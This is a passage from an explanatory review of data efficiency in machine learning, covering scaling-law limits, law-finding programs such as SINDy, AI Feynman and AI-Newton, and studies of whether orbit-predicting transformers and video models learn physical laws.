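Patel's limit applies only to models that start at the compute optimum. Developers often train small models on far more data than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. According to the law, an infinitely large model could match Llama's loss with about 55 times less data under the original constants, or about 170 times less under the new ones. Even with the larger reduction, it would need 90 billion tokens, about 450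 times a person's total.

Patel also says that different constants would not change the nature of the result. That is true for values near the fitted ones, but the formula is very sensitive to the exponents. If a and b were both 0.1, the factor would be 2^10, or about 1,000.

### Why the law may not apply to brains

The exponents are uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that DeepMind would have needed over 600,000 training runs to justify the precision it claimed, when it had probably done fewer than 500. Researchers usually fit the five constants by searching from thousands of starting points and keeping the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) discusses how quite different constants can fit the same runs almost equally well. This has little effect on predictions near the data, but it matters more for predictions about an infinitely large model, which extrapolate far beyond the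 data.

The form of the law matters too, because the derivation assumes that size and data contribute separately to the loss. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which they interact. When the laws were fitted to only part of one set of training runs, this law's average error on the most distant runs was 1.57, compared with 9.82 for the Chinchilla form. With the full set, their errors on those runs were about the same, at 2.32 and 2.46. The Chinchilla form may well be wrong far from the data, but these results do not show in which direction.

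All the runs behind such scaling laws also used the same approach to training. Developers had plenty of text but limited compute, so they looked for the best use of compute. Brains evolved under the opposite constraint, since a lifetime limits the data but a brain can grow larger if it gets more food. DeepMind's runs are therefore weak evidence of how a network with 100 trillion parameters would do on 200 million words, particularly if its developers had designed the training to save data.

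Loss may also be the wrong thing to match. One reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay pointed out that people would do much worse than language models at predicting the next token. If people can reason well without predicting text well, some of a model's trillions of tokens go towards a skill that people don't have. Another reader noted that ability may not improve smoothly as loss falls, so a larger model might cross a threshold and then learn new tasks from far fewer examples. Neither reader had evidence of such a threshold, but the derivation doesn't rule one out. A synapse is also not equivalent to a parameter, and nobody knows how many parameters it would take to do the work of one synapse, or whether the brain's way of learning follows a law of this form.

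Larger networks have helped with very little data in one narrow setting, Atari games. In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) built an agent that beat the human benchmark score on Atari 100K, which allows about two hours of play per game. They credit larger networks combined with other design choices that let those networks learn from so little play.

Network size may matter most for self-driving cars, as Knoche points out, because the network has to fit on the car's computer. The Tesla computer he considers has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. If driving follows a law like Chinchilla's, a network with N parameters cannot get below a loss of E + A/N^a, however many miles it trains on. As it nears that limit, each further improvement takes far more data than the last. The firms might therefore need some of their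 enormous mileage because the car's computer is small, not because their learning method is poor.

### Practice in imagination

Knoche's remaining cause is the lack of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a learner first builds a world model and then practises or plans inside it. A chess player does something similar when she tries out moves in her head. Language models mostly improve through actual attempts at tasks, so they cannot turn a few real attempts into many imagined ones. Programs that practise this way have learned some games from little actual play, though they usually need more computing.

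Byrnes doubts that a comparison with people should leave out imagined practice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, played about 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and imagined the rest, Byrnes would still count all 40 million, because someone who replays a game in her head pays little attention to the world, so imagined practice also takes up hours of her life. Lifetime hours would not limit imagined practice in this way if the brain rehearsed unconsciously at many times normal speed, but Byrnes finds that implausible.

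Byrnes also proposes a fairer version of the driving comparison. Any generic learning algorithm that researchers already know would get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. Byrnes says that no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it already, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. He rejects the explanation that such a system would work but be too large for a car or too expensive to train.

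Knoche agrees that some ideas are missing, especially for training world models that carry over to new situations. But he gives a 60% chance that a known kind of model-based learner, greatly scaled up, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. The learner would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current in-car computer. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, which is less than a fifth of a 16-year-old's waking life but nearly 900 times a teenager's 20 hours of practice. So even if Knoche is right, this learner would match people on lifetime data but still need far more driving data than they do.

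### What remains unexplained

Nobody has run Byrnes's test, so nobody has measured the gap between a person and a machine with comparable experience. For language, the Chinchilla law implies that enlarging a compute-optimal model without limit would still leave it needing about 6,000 to 70,000 times as much data as a person. Inherited assumptions, the senses, richer feedback and the freedom to choose what to explore may account for much of the difference, but there is no reliable figure for how much any of them contributes. People blind from birth are the hardest case for Knoche's explanation, because they become as capable as anyone else with little of the visual data his comparison relies on. It is also hard to explain why a pretrained model, which already has a great deal of background knowledge, needs far more practice than a student to learn a new skill.

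According to step 2, machines use more data than people because they fit patterns instead of inferring rules. None of these comparisons tests that directly, because people and models differ in size, background knowledge and feedback as well as in how they learn. A fair test would give two learners the same observations and starting knowledge, and let only one search for the rule.

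## How do programs built to find physical laws work?

A fair test of step 2 needs a learner that does search for rules. Such programs date back at least to 1981, when one called BACON.5 found conservation laws in tables of numbers. Most use symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits measurements. The program has to find both the form of the formula and the numbers in it, whereas in ordinary regression a person chooses the form, such as a straight line, and the program only adjusts the numbers. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) gives Johannes Kepler as an early example of symbolic regression. He got access to the world's best tables of planetary orbits in 1601 and needed four years and about 40 failed attempts to find that Mars moves in an ellipse.

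The search is hard because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. An alphabet of 15 symbols gives about 577 billion strings of ten symbols. Each program below narrows the search in its own way, and each relies on something people gave it in advance. That help matters here because a learner with fewer candidate rules needs less data, as learning theory shows.

### SINDy: choosing terms from a list

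*Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) introduced SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). SINDy assumes that the equation has only a few terms, all from a list the user supplies.

Consider a weight that bounces on a spring and gradually slows down because of friction, which physicists call a damped oscillator. Suppose its true law is a = −4x − 0.4v, where x is its position, v its velocity and a its acceleration, in metres and seconds. SINDy would find the law like this:

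1. Record x and v at many moments, and measure or calculate a, the rate at which v changes.
2. Build a library of candidate terms, such as 1, x, v, x², xv and v², and work out the value of each at every moment.
3. Fit a as a weighted sum of all six terms by least squares, which means choosing the weights that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Slightly noisy data might give a = 0.01 − 3.96x − 0.43v + 0.05x² − 0.03xv + 0.02v².
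4. Delete every term whose weight is below a chosen cutoff. A cutoff of 0.1 leaves only x and v.
5. Fit again with the terms that remain, which might give a = −3.99x − 0.40v, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until the list stops changing.
6. Read off the equation.

Exact measurements at six well-chosen moments would be enough to determine the six weights. Brunton and colleagues tested SINDy with a larger library, which went up to fifth powers and so had 21 candidate terms for each equation. SINDy picked the right terms for both an ordinary damped oscillator and one with cubic terms.

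The cutoff can delete a real effect. If the friction term in the example had a coefficient of 0.05, a cutoff of 0.1 would remove it, and the resulting equation would predict that the weight bounces forever. The actual bounce would shrink to 37% of its original size in 40 seconds. Brunton and colleagues suggest choosing the cutoff by testing the equations on data that weren't used to fit them.

Noise causes more trouble when the program has to calculate velocities from positions. If positions are measured every 0.01 seconds and each is accurate to 1 mm, a velocity calculated from two consecutive positions can be wrong by 0.2 metres per second. Brunton and colleagues smooth the data to reduce such errors. *A toolkit for data-driven discovery of governing equations in high-noise regimes* (2021) describes later versions, which instead average the equation over a region of the data.

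SINDy also did well on the Lorenz equations, a simplified, chaotic model of convection in the atmosphere. With three variables and powers up to five, each of the three equations had 56 candidate terms. SINDy picked the seven correct terms out of 168 and got their weights to within 0.03%. It used 100,000 recorded moments. When Brunton and colleagues added noise, they added it to the rates of change, not to the variables.

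A longer list of terms can make SINDy's answer ambiguous. In a simpler system with three variables, SINDy found the right equations with powers up to two or three, but when the list also included fourth and fifth powers, combinations of high powers could imitate the true motion. *Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018) gives two conditions for success: someone has measured the right variables, and the terms in the list can express the law.

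### The AI Physicist: several small theories

SINDy looks for one set of equations that covers all the data. *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning* (Wu and Tegmark, 2019) describes a program for worlds in which different laws hold in different places. In one simulation, a ball bounces off walls and moves through one region with gravity, another with a spring-like force and a third with electric and magnetic forces. The program receives only the ball's successive positions. It has to predict each position from the previous two and work out where each law applies.

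Wu and Tegmark's program starts with several small neural networks, which they call theories, and trains them to specialise. For each position, it combines the networks' errors using the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest error. If two networks have errors of 1 and 100, the harmonic mean is 1.98. Halving the larger error lowers the mean to 1.96, while halving the smaller one lowers it to about 1. Training therefore improves each network most on the positions it already predicts better than the others do. A separate part of the program learns which network to use where.

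The program then turns the networks into formulas by applying the minimum description length principle. At its usual precision, the number 1.4999917 takes about 33 bits, but the fraction 3/2 takes only 3. In one region, this step cut a formula from 213 bits to 56 without increasing the bits needed for the errors. For horizontal motion the result was

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + 0.010882

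This means the ball covers 0.010882 more distance in each time step than in the one before, so its acceleration is constant. The program then compares formulas of similar length from different worlds. Where they differ only in a number such as 0.010882, it replaces the number with a parameter, giving one general law for all of them. It stores what it has learned and tries it first in each new world.

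Wu and Tegmark report that the program's squared prediction errors were about a billion times smaller than those of an ordinary network of comparable size, which puts a typical prediction about 30,000 times closer to the true position. To see what happens with less data, they ran three learners on 40 new worlds: the ordinary network, the program with no experience, and the program after training on 40 earlier worlds. The table gives the ratio of the network's median squared error to the program's.

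| Share of the data used | Program with no experience | Program after 40 worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 billion | 13 billion |
| 10% | 17,000 | 24 million |
| 5% | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| 1% | 17 | 31 |

Searching for laws helped with every amount of data, but by far the most when data were plentiful. With 1% of the data, the experienced program's predictions were only about five or six times closer than the network's. Experience made a large difference to accuracy only with 10% of the data, but it also made learning faster. With 1% of the data, the experienced program needed 35 passes to reach a squared error of 0.01, while the inexperienced program needed 235 and the network nearly 400.

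The comparison with the inexperienced program is close to a fair test of step 2, because both learners had the same data and no earlier worlds to learn from. But the program also divided each world into regions, which the single network could not do explicitly. Wu and Tegmark acknowledge that an ordinary network could easily have made the forecasts if someone had labelled the regions in advance. Some of the improvement therefore came from separating the regions, not from finding formulas. The accuracy figures also exclude the small areas near boundaries, where the ball's motion is harder to predict.

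The program lost its advantage on a harder problem, a charged double pendulum swinging through two electric fields. It usually identified the regions of the two fields correctly, but it didn't fully solve any of these worlds, and its prediction errors were about the same as the network's.

### AI Feynman: breaking a formula into parts

AI Feynman, the program that Udrescu and Tegmark describe, searches for a formula that fits a table of data, where each row lists some inputs and the resulting value. Users supply the physical units of every variable and a set of operations the formula can use, such as addition, square root and sine.

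The program begins with the units. Suppose the unknown formula gives the potential energy of a mass m at height z, where gravity has strength g. Energy has units of kg·m²/s², and the only product of powers of m, g and z with those units is mgz. The program then only has to find the constant that multiplies mgz, and one exact row of data would be enough for that.

For harder formulas, the program tries simple polynomials and then every string of symbols in order of length. If these attempts fail, it trains a neural network to imitate the unknown formula and uses the network to look for a way to simplify the formula. For example, if adding the same amount to two coordinates leaves the output unchanged, only the difference between them matters, and one variable can replace two. The program also tests whether the formula splits into two factors with no variables in common. Splitting greatly shortens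 the search, because two formulas of five symbols each require trying about 1.5 million strings, instead of 577 billion for one formula of ten.

The program solved Newton's law of gravitation this way, with the two masses, their six coordinates and the gravitational constant G as inputs. It first used the units to reduce the nine inputs to six. Using the neural network, it then found that two pairs of these mattered only through their differences, which left four variables. The network also revealed that the formula could be split into two parts, one containing a single variable and the other containing the remaining three. The program fitted a polynomial to one part and to the reciprocal of the other.

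Udrescu and Tegmark tested their program, AI Feynman, on 100 formulas from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, a university physics course. It recovered all of them, compared with 71 for Eureqa, a commercial program that evolves formulas by mutation and selection. On 20 harder formulas from other textbooks, AI Feynman solved 90% and Eureqa solved 15%. Without the variables' units, AI Feynman would have missed at least seven of the first 100.

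Each formula came with 100,000 rows of exact values, with most inputs drawn at random between 1 and 5. Udrescu and Tegmark found that ten rows were enough for many formulas, particularly those largely determined by their units, but the law of gravitation needed a million. The review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) also notes that the network's symmetry tests relied on a large amount of data. The program could tolerate 1% noise for the easiest formulas but only 0.001% for the law of gravitation. An error of 1%, like that of the stopwatch in the falling-ball example, would be a thousand times too large for that law.

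*Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (2023) points out another limitation of these tests, which treat constants of nature such as G as inputs that vary, though no experimenter can vary G. Physicists also know about G only because they have the law of gravitation, so listing it among the inputs gives the program part of the answer.

### AI-Newton: making new concepts

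The programs described so far look for relations among quantities that people have chosen. *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that defines some of its own quantities. The researchers gave it 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs, slopes and planets, including random measurement errors. For each experiment, the program received a list of the objects, their arrangement, the experimental settings, and each object's position at each time. It started without the concepts of velocity, mass, force or energy.

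AI-Newton works in repeated trials. In each one it chooses an experiment and a few concepts, balancing those that have been useful against those it has rarely tried. It then searches for relations among them using algebra and rates of change. If it finds a quantity that stays constant during the experiment, it names the quantity and can use it in later trials. To define mass, for example, it records the procedure of hanging a ball from a certain spring and measuring how far the spring stretches. In some runs it instead defined mass by how fast a ball oscillates on a spring. It can also detect that the two procedures give equivalent values.

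When a law that has held in several experiments fails in a new one, AI-Newton looks for a simple term to add that would make the law work again. For instance, it found that total kinetic energy, the energy of motion, stays the same in collisions between elastic balls, but that rule fails for a ball on a spring. A 1 kg ball on a spring of stiffness 4 newtons per metre, released from rest half a metre from the middle, has no kinetic energy at first but 0.5 joules as it passes the middle. The spring's stored energy meanwhile falls from 0.5 joules to zero, so adding a term for it makes the total constant. AI-Newton added such terms for springs, gravity near the ground and gravity between planets, and so arrived at the general conservation of energy.

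Having concepts also keeps the search manageable. The full equation for a ball attached to a spring on a tilted slope is long and would be hard to find by direct search. AI-Newton can derive it from a short general law by filling in the details of the experiment.

In runs of up to 1,200 trials, the program found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws on average. The laws included conservation of energy, the law of gravitation and Newton's second law, which differed from its usual form by a factor of 2. The program still found the important laws with some experiments removed at random, although the time it needed changed. These results don't show that it needs little data, because a single simulated experiment can supply any number of measurements. Its ability to reuse a law across experiments still matters for step 3, since one law then covers many systems.

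### How much did people supply?

| Program | Supplied variables | Functions it could use | Noise | Data | Tests beyond the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINDy, Lorenz equations | Three variables and their rates of change | 56 polynomial terms per equation | Added to the rates of change | 100,000 moments | A longer run of the same system |
| AI Physicist | Successive positions of the moving object | Small neural networks, later simplified to formulas | Practically none, given its tiny errors | 1% to 100% of the positions in each world | None outside the same kinds of worlds |
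| AI Feynman | Up to nine variables, with units | Arithmetic, roots, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometry | Tolerated 0.001% to 1%, depending on the formula | 10 to 1,000,000 rows | None, but the formula had to match exactly |
| AI-Newton | Objects, arrangement, settings, positions and times | Algebra and rates of change | Random errors | 46 simulated experiments | Laws carried over to other experiments in the set |

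The obvious criticism of these programs is that people did the hard part by choosing the variables and isolating the system. For the damped oscillator, if someone supplies 21 terms and the law is known to use two of them, there are only 210 possible pairs. Picking one takes less than 8 bits of information, plus whatever is needed to set the two weights. A learner watching the spring through a camera would first have to discover that position and velocity were the quantities to follow.

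SINDy's most impressive result shows how much this help can matter. Brunton and colleagues simulated the swirling wake behind a cylinder in a flowing fluid, using 292,500 numbers to describe the flow at each moment. They reduced the flow to three coordinates before applying SINDy, which then found the form of a model that had taken experts nearly 30 years to work out. One of the three coordinates came from the work that had settled the experts' debate.

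They also had to include runs that started away from the wake's final, regular oscillation. Without those runs, SINDy returned an incorrect equation with cubic terms. Even the equation found with them only roughly matched a new run that began with an oscillation twice the usual size.

People have often supplied information about the noise as well. *Discovering Empirical Equations from Robot-Collected Data* (1997) objected that BACON's users had to tell it how large the measurement errors were, and argued that a discovery program should work this out from the data. If users set the value too high, the program accepts wrong formulas, and if they set it too low, it rejects correct ones.

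AI-Newton answers part of this criticism well, because it built concepts without being given mass or energy in advance. The AI Physicist also did some of the isolating itself when it divided its worlds into regions. But people had already divided AI-Newton's world into balls, springs and slopes, each with exact coordinates. They had also given its language a category for properties that belong to an object, such as mass, and some of its experiments were simple ones that made those properties easy to measure.

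Finding a law can be hard even after the variables are chosen. Kepler already had the planets' positions and still spent years finding the shape of an orbit. Symbolic regression can automate much of this work. Newton's contribution depended more on new concepts, and Brunton and colleagues note that his laws made it possible to land a spacecraft on the Moon, which Kepler's ellipses alone could not have done.

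### Results from real measurements

*Computer Learns to Reason Like Isaac Newton* (Fox, 2010) describes a program by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell University that derived known physical laws from real data within hours. The data came from the kinds of mechanics experiments that college students do, which carefully isolate a system.

Messier measurements can lead a program to the wrong law. Daily Philosophy's *More Aristotle than Galileo?* describes a machine-learning program that received data from experiments with falling bodies. From the measurements alone, it would "yield an Aristotelian theory of gravitation", in which heavier objects fall faster. Air resistance can easily produce this pattern, as the table-tennis ball showed. A rule based on weight could fit such drops but would fail on the Moon. To find Galileo's law, a program has to treat the air as a separate influence,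 a step that simulations usually take care of.

Background knowledge can reduce the number of measurements a program needs. According to ScienceBlog, a program called AI-Descartes can find reliable equations from as few as ten data points, even noisy ones. But its users have to write the relevant scientific theory into it first, which is difficult when nobody is sure which theory applies.

A previously unknown law would be stronger evidence than any of these rediscoveries, particularly if it also predicted new measurements. Tsinghua University (2026) presents a law-finding program as a tool for space physics and expects the approach to work in fluid dynamics and condensed matter physics too. Such a tool would be valuable, but its usefulness in one field would not show that it could choose its own variables in another.

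Peking University's *PKU Research Team Makes AI System that Autonomously Detects Scientific Laws* (2025) credits AI-Newton with discovering fundamental laws from experimental data, although Fang and colleagues tested it on simulated experiments. In the talk *AI Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Jian, one of AI-Newton's developers, proposes combining it with agents based on language models to make real discoveries. Their broad knowledge from pretraining might help these agents choose variables in an unfamiliar system, but pretraining would also make their lifetime data enormous.

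## Do networks trained only to predict learn the underlying laws?

People designed the programs in the last section to look for formulas. Most large AI models are instead trained to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text or the next frame of a video. A model might learn a physical law from this training, since the law would help it predict. If so, step 2 would be wrong about current methods, and nobody would need to invent a new kind of learner.

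Kepler could predict where a planet would be without a correct account of the force that moved it. Newton later supplied that account with his law of gravitation. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to make the same kind of prediction as Kepler, then tested whether it had also learned Newton's law.

### Predicting orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They recorded 1,000 positions per system, either a week or six months apart, and turned each position's two coordinates into two tokens, for a total of 20 billion. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token, much as developers pretrain language models.

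The network predicted almost perfectly, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. Its R², the share of the variation in a quantity that predictions account for, was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. For predictions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that each planet would stay where it was.

A program that only fitted ellipses could also pass this test without representing force. The new systems came from the same simulator as the training data, with the same mix of stars and orbits, so the result shows that the network generalises within its training distribution.

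### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned with an inductive bias probe, which examines how a network learns something new. Someone who knows Newton's laws can work out an unfamiliar quantity from a few examples, because they can tell from the laws which differences between two situations matter. A network that had learned the laws should be able to do the same.

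It is easiest to follow in a simple game, where a counter moves along a row of five squares. The network sees only lists of moves (left, right or stay). Different lists can lead to the same square, and only the square affects which moves are possible next. The probe has six steps:

1. Train a network to predict the next move in many lists.
2. Invent a task by giving each square the label 0 or 1 at random.
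3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples with their labels. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained network on a small set of data.
4. Use the copy to label lists it has not seen.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 100 invented tasks, starting from the original network each time.
6. Check whether lists that lead to the same square get the same label, and whether lists that lead to different squares often get different ones.

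Because the labels are random, the network cannot have learned them in pretraining. It can do well with so few examples only if it already tends to group lists by the square they lead to.

The transformer always ranked a legal move first, but it scored only 0.48 on the first check and 0.68 on the second, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a running memory after each move, scored 0.78 and 0.92 after training on the same data, so a network's design affects what it learns.

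For orbits, the counterpart of the square is the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine what happens next under Newton's laws. Vafa and colleagues invented 100 quantities that depended only on these and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. They compared the copies with an oracle, a simple learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The copies should have given similar answers for two situations whenever the oracle did, but they often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for nearly identical ones.

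### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. When they supplied the true force at 1% of the points for our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula that described its predictions.

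Symbolic regression on five samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's law. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), with no dependence on distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. That may overstate the result, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and symbolic regression returns the best-fitting formula it finds even when no short formula fits the predictions. The formulas are good evidence that the network followed no single simple law, but weaker evidence that it followed a different one for each sample.

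For comparison, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple learner that predicts from the two most similar cases it has stored. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from this learner's predictions in all five samples, so the search was able to find the right law. This learner contained no law either, but it succeeded because people had described each case in the right variables, as they had for the law-finding programs. The transformer seems to have lacked a good description of the system at least as much as it lacked a formula.

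The network might have had no way to work out the mass of a light planet orbiting a heavy star, because the planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, although the force on it does. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body's motion reveals the mass of the other. Its predictions gave the formula m₁/e^r, which leaves out the second mass and is still wrong about distance.

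### Othello and language models

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves from 20 million games, without showing them a board. The networks' top predictions were legal moves at least 99% of the time. But pretraining didn't make the transformer better at recognizing when different move lists led to the same board (it scored 0.70, versus 0.71 without pretraining), and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart (0.62, versus 0.84 without pretraining).

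The networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the reconstructed board still allowed exactly the same moves as the true one. A network can predict legal moves without distinguishing between such boards.

The pretrained transformer still correctly identified which player had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for an untrained one. A network can therefore apply what it has learned to new tasks without having a complete model of the game.

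Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, a model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force on it at ten of them, but the prompt did not say that these ten numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other 440 moments were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them. The law was almost certainly in the models' pretraining data, so they probably failed because they did not recognise that it applied. The force multiplied by the squared distance between the planet and its sun is constant, so one example would have been enough to calculate the rest. Newer models might do better, and five solar systems are a small sample.

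### How the network represented space

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the orbit network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate's range, 100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide, each with its own token. At the start of training, the network represents neighbouring bins no more similarly than distant ones, so it has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

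Liu and colleagues tried to read each bin's position from the numbers that represented it in the trained network, and got an R² of only about 0.86. The network had roughly the right layout, but a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network with such a poor map can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance. Their results from a simpler experiment with waves imply that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally accurate map.

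Giving the network the coordinates as plain numbers avoids this problem but creates another. To predict a long path, the network uses each prediction as input for the next, and small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to cope with such errors. With the right amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tried.

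### Two positions or a hundred

Fixing these problems still did not produce Newton's law. The remaining problem was the context, meaning how many past positions the network could use. Newton's laws need only two, as in the formula that Wu and Tegmark's program found for its ball:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Gravity causes the planet's acceleration here. A network given only two positions cannot fit a curve to the planet's past path, so it has to compute something like the acceleration.

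Liu and colleagues trained networks with different contexts and examined them with linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of a network's internal activations gives a particular quantity. These are the best R² values they found.

| Past positions available | Force on the planet | Shape of its ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When given two positions, the network represented Newton's forces very accurately, and when given 100, it represented Kepler's ellipses. It predicted better with 100. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise than using two positions, where an error in either one directly affects the next prediction.

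So learning the law of force was not the best way to predict familiar orbits. Training only for accuracy then does not favor Newton's account over Kepler's, and more data of the same kind would not change that. This supports part of step 2, because the network did not infer the forces that produced the data. But an ellipse is itself a compact rule, so "fitting patterns" and "inferring rules" are not clear opposites here.

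The two rules would give different predictions in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a spacecraft briefly fires its engine while orbiting the Sun. The force rule works again once it has two positions from after the burn, but an ellipse fitted to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one. Liu and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that a network that represents forces would generalise much further outside its training distribution, in line with step 3.

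### Why a readable force is weaker evidence

Reading a force from a network's activations is a weaker test than the inductive bias probe, so the second paper does not simply overturn the first. Such a reading shows that the information is present, but not that the network would use it in a new task. Vafa and colleagues point out that a probe of activations may find several different descriptions in them, so it cannot show which one the network relies on. The person running the probe also has to know what to look for. Liu and colleagues did not run the transfer test that the earlier network failed on their two-position network.

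Their problem was also easier because every planet orbited a star of the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In the earlier study, the stars ranged from half to five times the Sun's mass. Two positions can reveal a planet's velocity but not its acceleration, so a network would need at least a third position to infer the star's mass. The people who chose to use two positions also already knew the form of Newton's laws, although this choice is a much smaller hint than a list of possible terms or a set of physical units.

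### Moving balls in generated video

Video models have to find objects in the picture before they can learn how those objects move. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied whether such models learn physical laws from video. They trained video generators from scratch on simple simulated scenes, including a ball rolling at constant speed, and had each one produce the rest of a video from its first three frames. They reasoned that a model that had learned the law should give reasonable predictions in any situation, including speeds and sizes absent from its training data.

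With 3 million training videos, the error in the ball's speed was 0.012 within the training range, close to the measurement error of 0.010. Outside the range, it was 0.427. Neither more data nor a larger model reliably reduced the error outside the range, even though the only law to learn was that the ball keeps its speed.

Further tests suggested that the generators copied similar training examples. When the training videos contained only slow and fast balls, a ball of medium speed tended to become slow or fast. After training on fast balls rolling in both directions, a generator sometimes made a slow ball reverse. Kang and colleagues also trained a generator on red balls and blue squares and then gave it a blue ball. It turned the ball into a square in every test, matching the training examples by colour rather than shape.

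The generators did better with new combinations of familiar objects. In scenes where four kinds of object fell and collided with a ball, raising the number of combinations in training from 6 to 60 reduced the share of implausible videos for unseen combinations from 67% to 10%. The number of videos also rose tenfold, but Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement more to the variety of combinations than to the number of videos. Much everyday generalisation may also involve new combinations of familiar things, which does not require a learner to extrapolate a law beyond the range it was trained on.

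These were small models from 2024, with at most 456 million parameters. The problem has persisted in larger ones. According to *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), recent evaluations show that current video models still struggle to extrapolate even simple mechanics. *Apple-π* (2026) found that these models generally did worse when one law takes over from another, such as when a falling object hits something and transfers momentum to it.

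People can improve the results by supplying the physics. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) describes a generator trained with rewards for motion that obeys Newton's laws. It handled higher drops, faster throws and steeper ramps better than a generator given only more example videos. As with the law-finding programs, the help came from people who knew what form the answer should take.

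### Surprise at impossible events

The most encouraging results come from V-JEPA, a family of video networks based on LeCun's proposal for world models. V-JEPA predicts an abstract summary of the missing parts of a video instead of every pixel. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, using a method psychologists use on babies. They showed it pairs of videos, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never reappearing. The network passed if its prediction error, which they treat as surprise, was larger for the impossible video.

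Without training on the task, V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98% of the time on a test called IntPhys, where guessing gives 50%. On two other tests it scored 66% and 62%. It did well on whether objects persist when out of sight, but did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other.

A version trained on only 128 hours of video still did better than chance on IntPhys. A baby awake for ten hours a day would see that much in less than two weeks. So a network may not need much more data than a person to learn a few basic expectations about objects. Garrido and colleagues also take this result as evidence that such knowledge does not have to be built in.

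Scores were much lower on harder scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) used realistic scenery, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects were out of sight. V-JEPA scored 54% on this test, down from 98% on the original. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%, while people scored 96%. The version trained on 128 hours might therefore have learned expectations that work only in simple scenes.

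Prediction error may also measure something other than physical surprise. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each case the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform to stop it, so the error depended more on the ball's path than on whether that path was physically possible.

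This does not account for the original 98%. In the IntPhys tests, an outcome that is possible in one pair of videos is impossible in the matching pair, so a network that always found stopping more surprising would score 50%. But this tendency does make a high error in a single video hard to interpret. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) adds that a score averaged over the whole picture may reflect differences unrelated to the impossible event. *LeWorldModel* (2026) tested a related network and found that its error was consistently higher when objects jumped to a new place. Hristov and colleagues found that changing colours also raised that network's error, even though the physical situation stayed the same.

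*LikePhys* (2025) applies a similar test to video generators. A generator passes if it gives a physically valid video a higher probability than an invalid one that looks almost the same.

### What each test accepts as a law

These tests set very different standards, and a learner could pass most of them without knowing the law in question.

| Test | What counts as success | How a learner could pass without the law |
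|---|---|---|
| Predicting new orbits | Accurate positions in unseen systems from the same simulator | By fitting ellipses |
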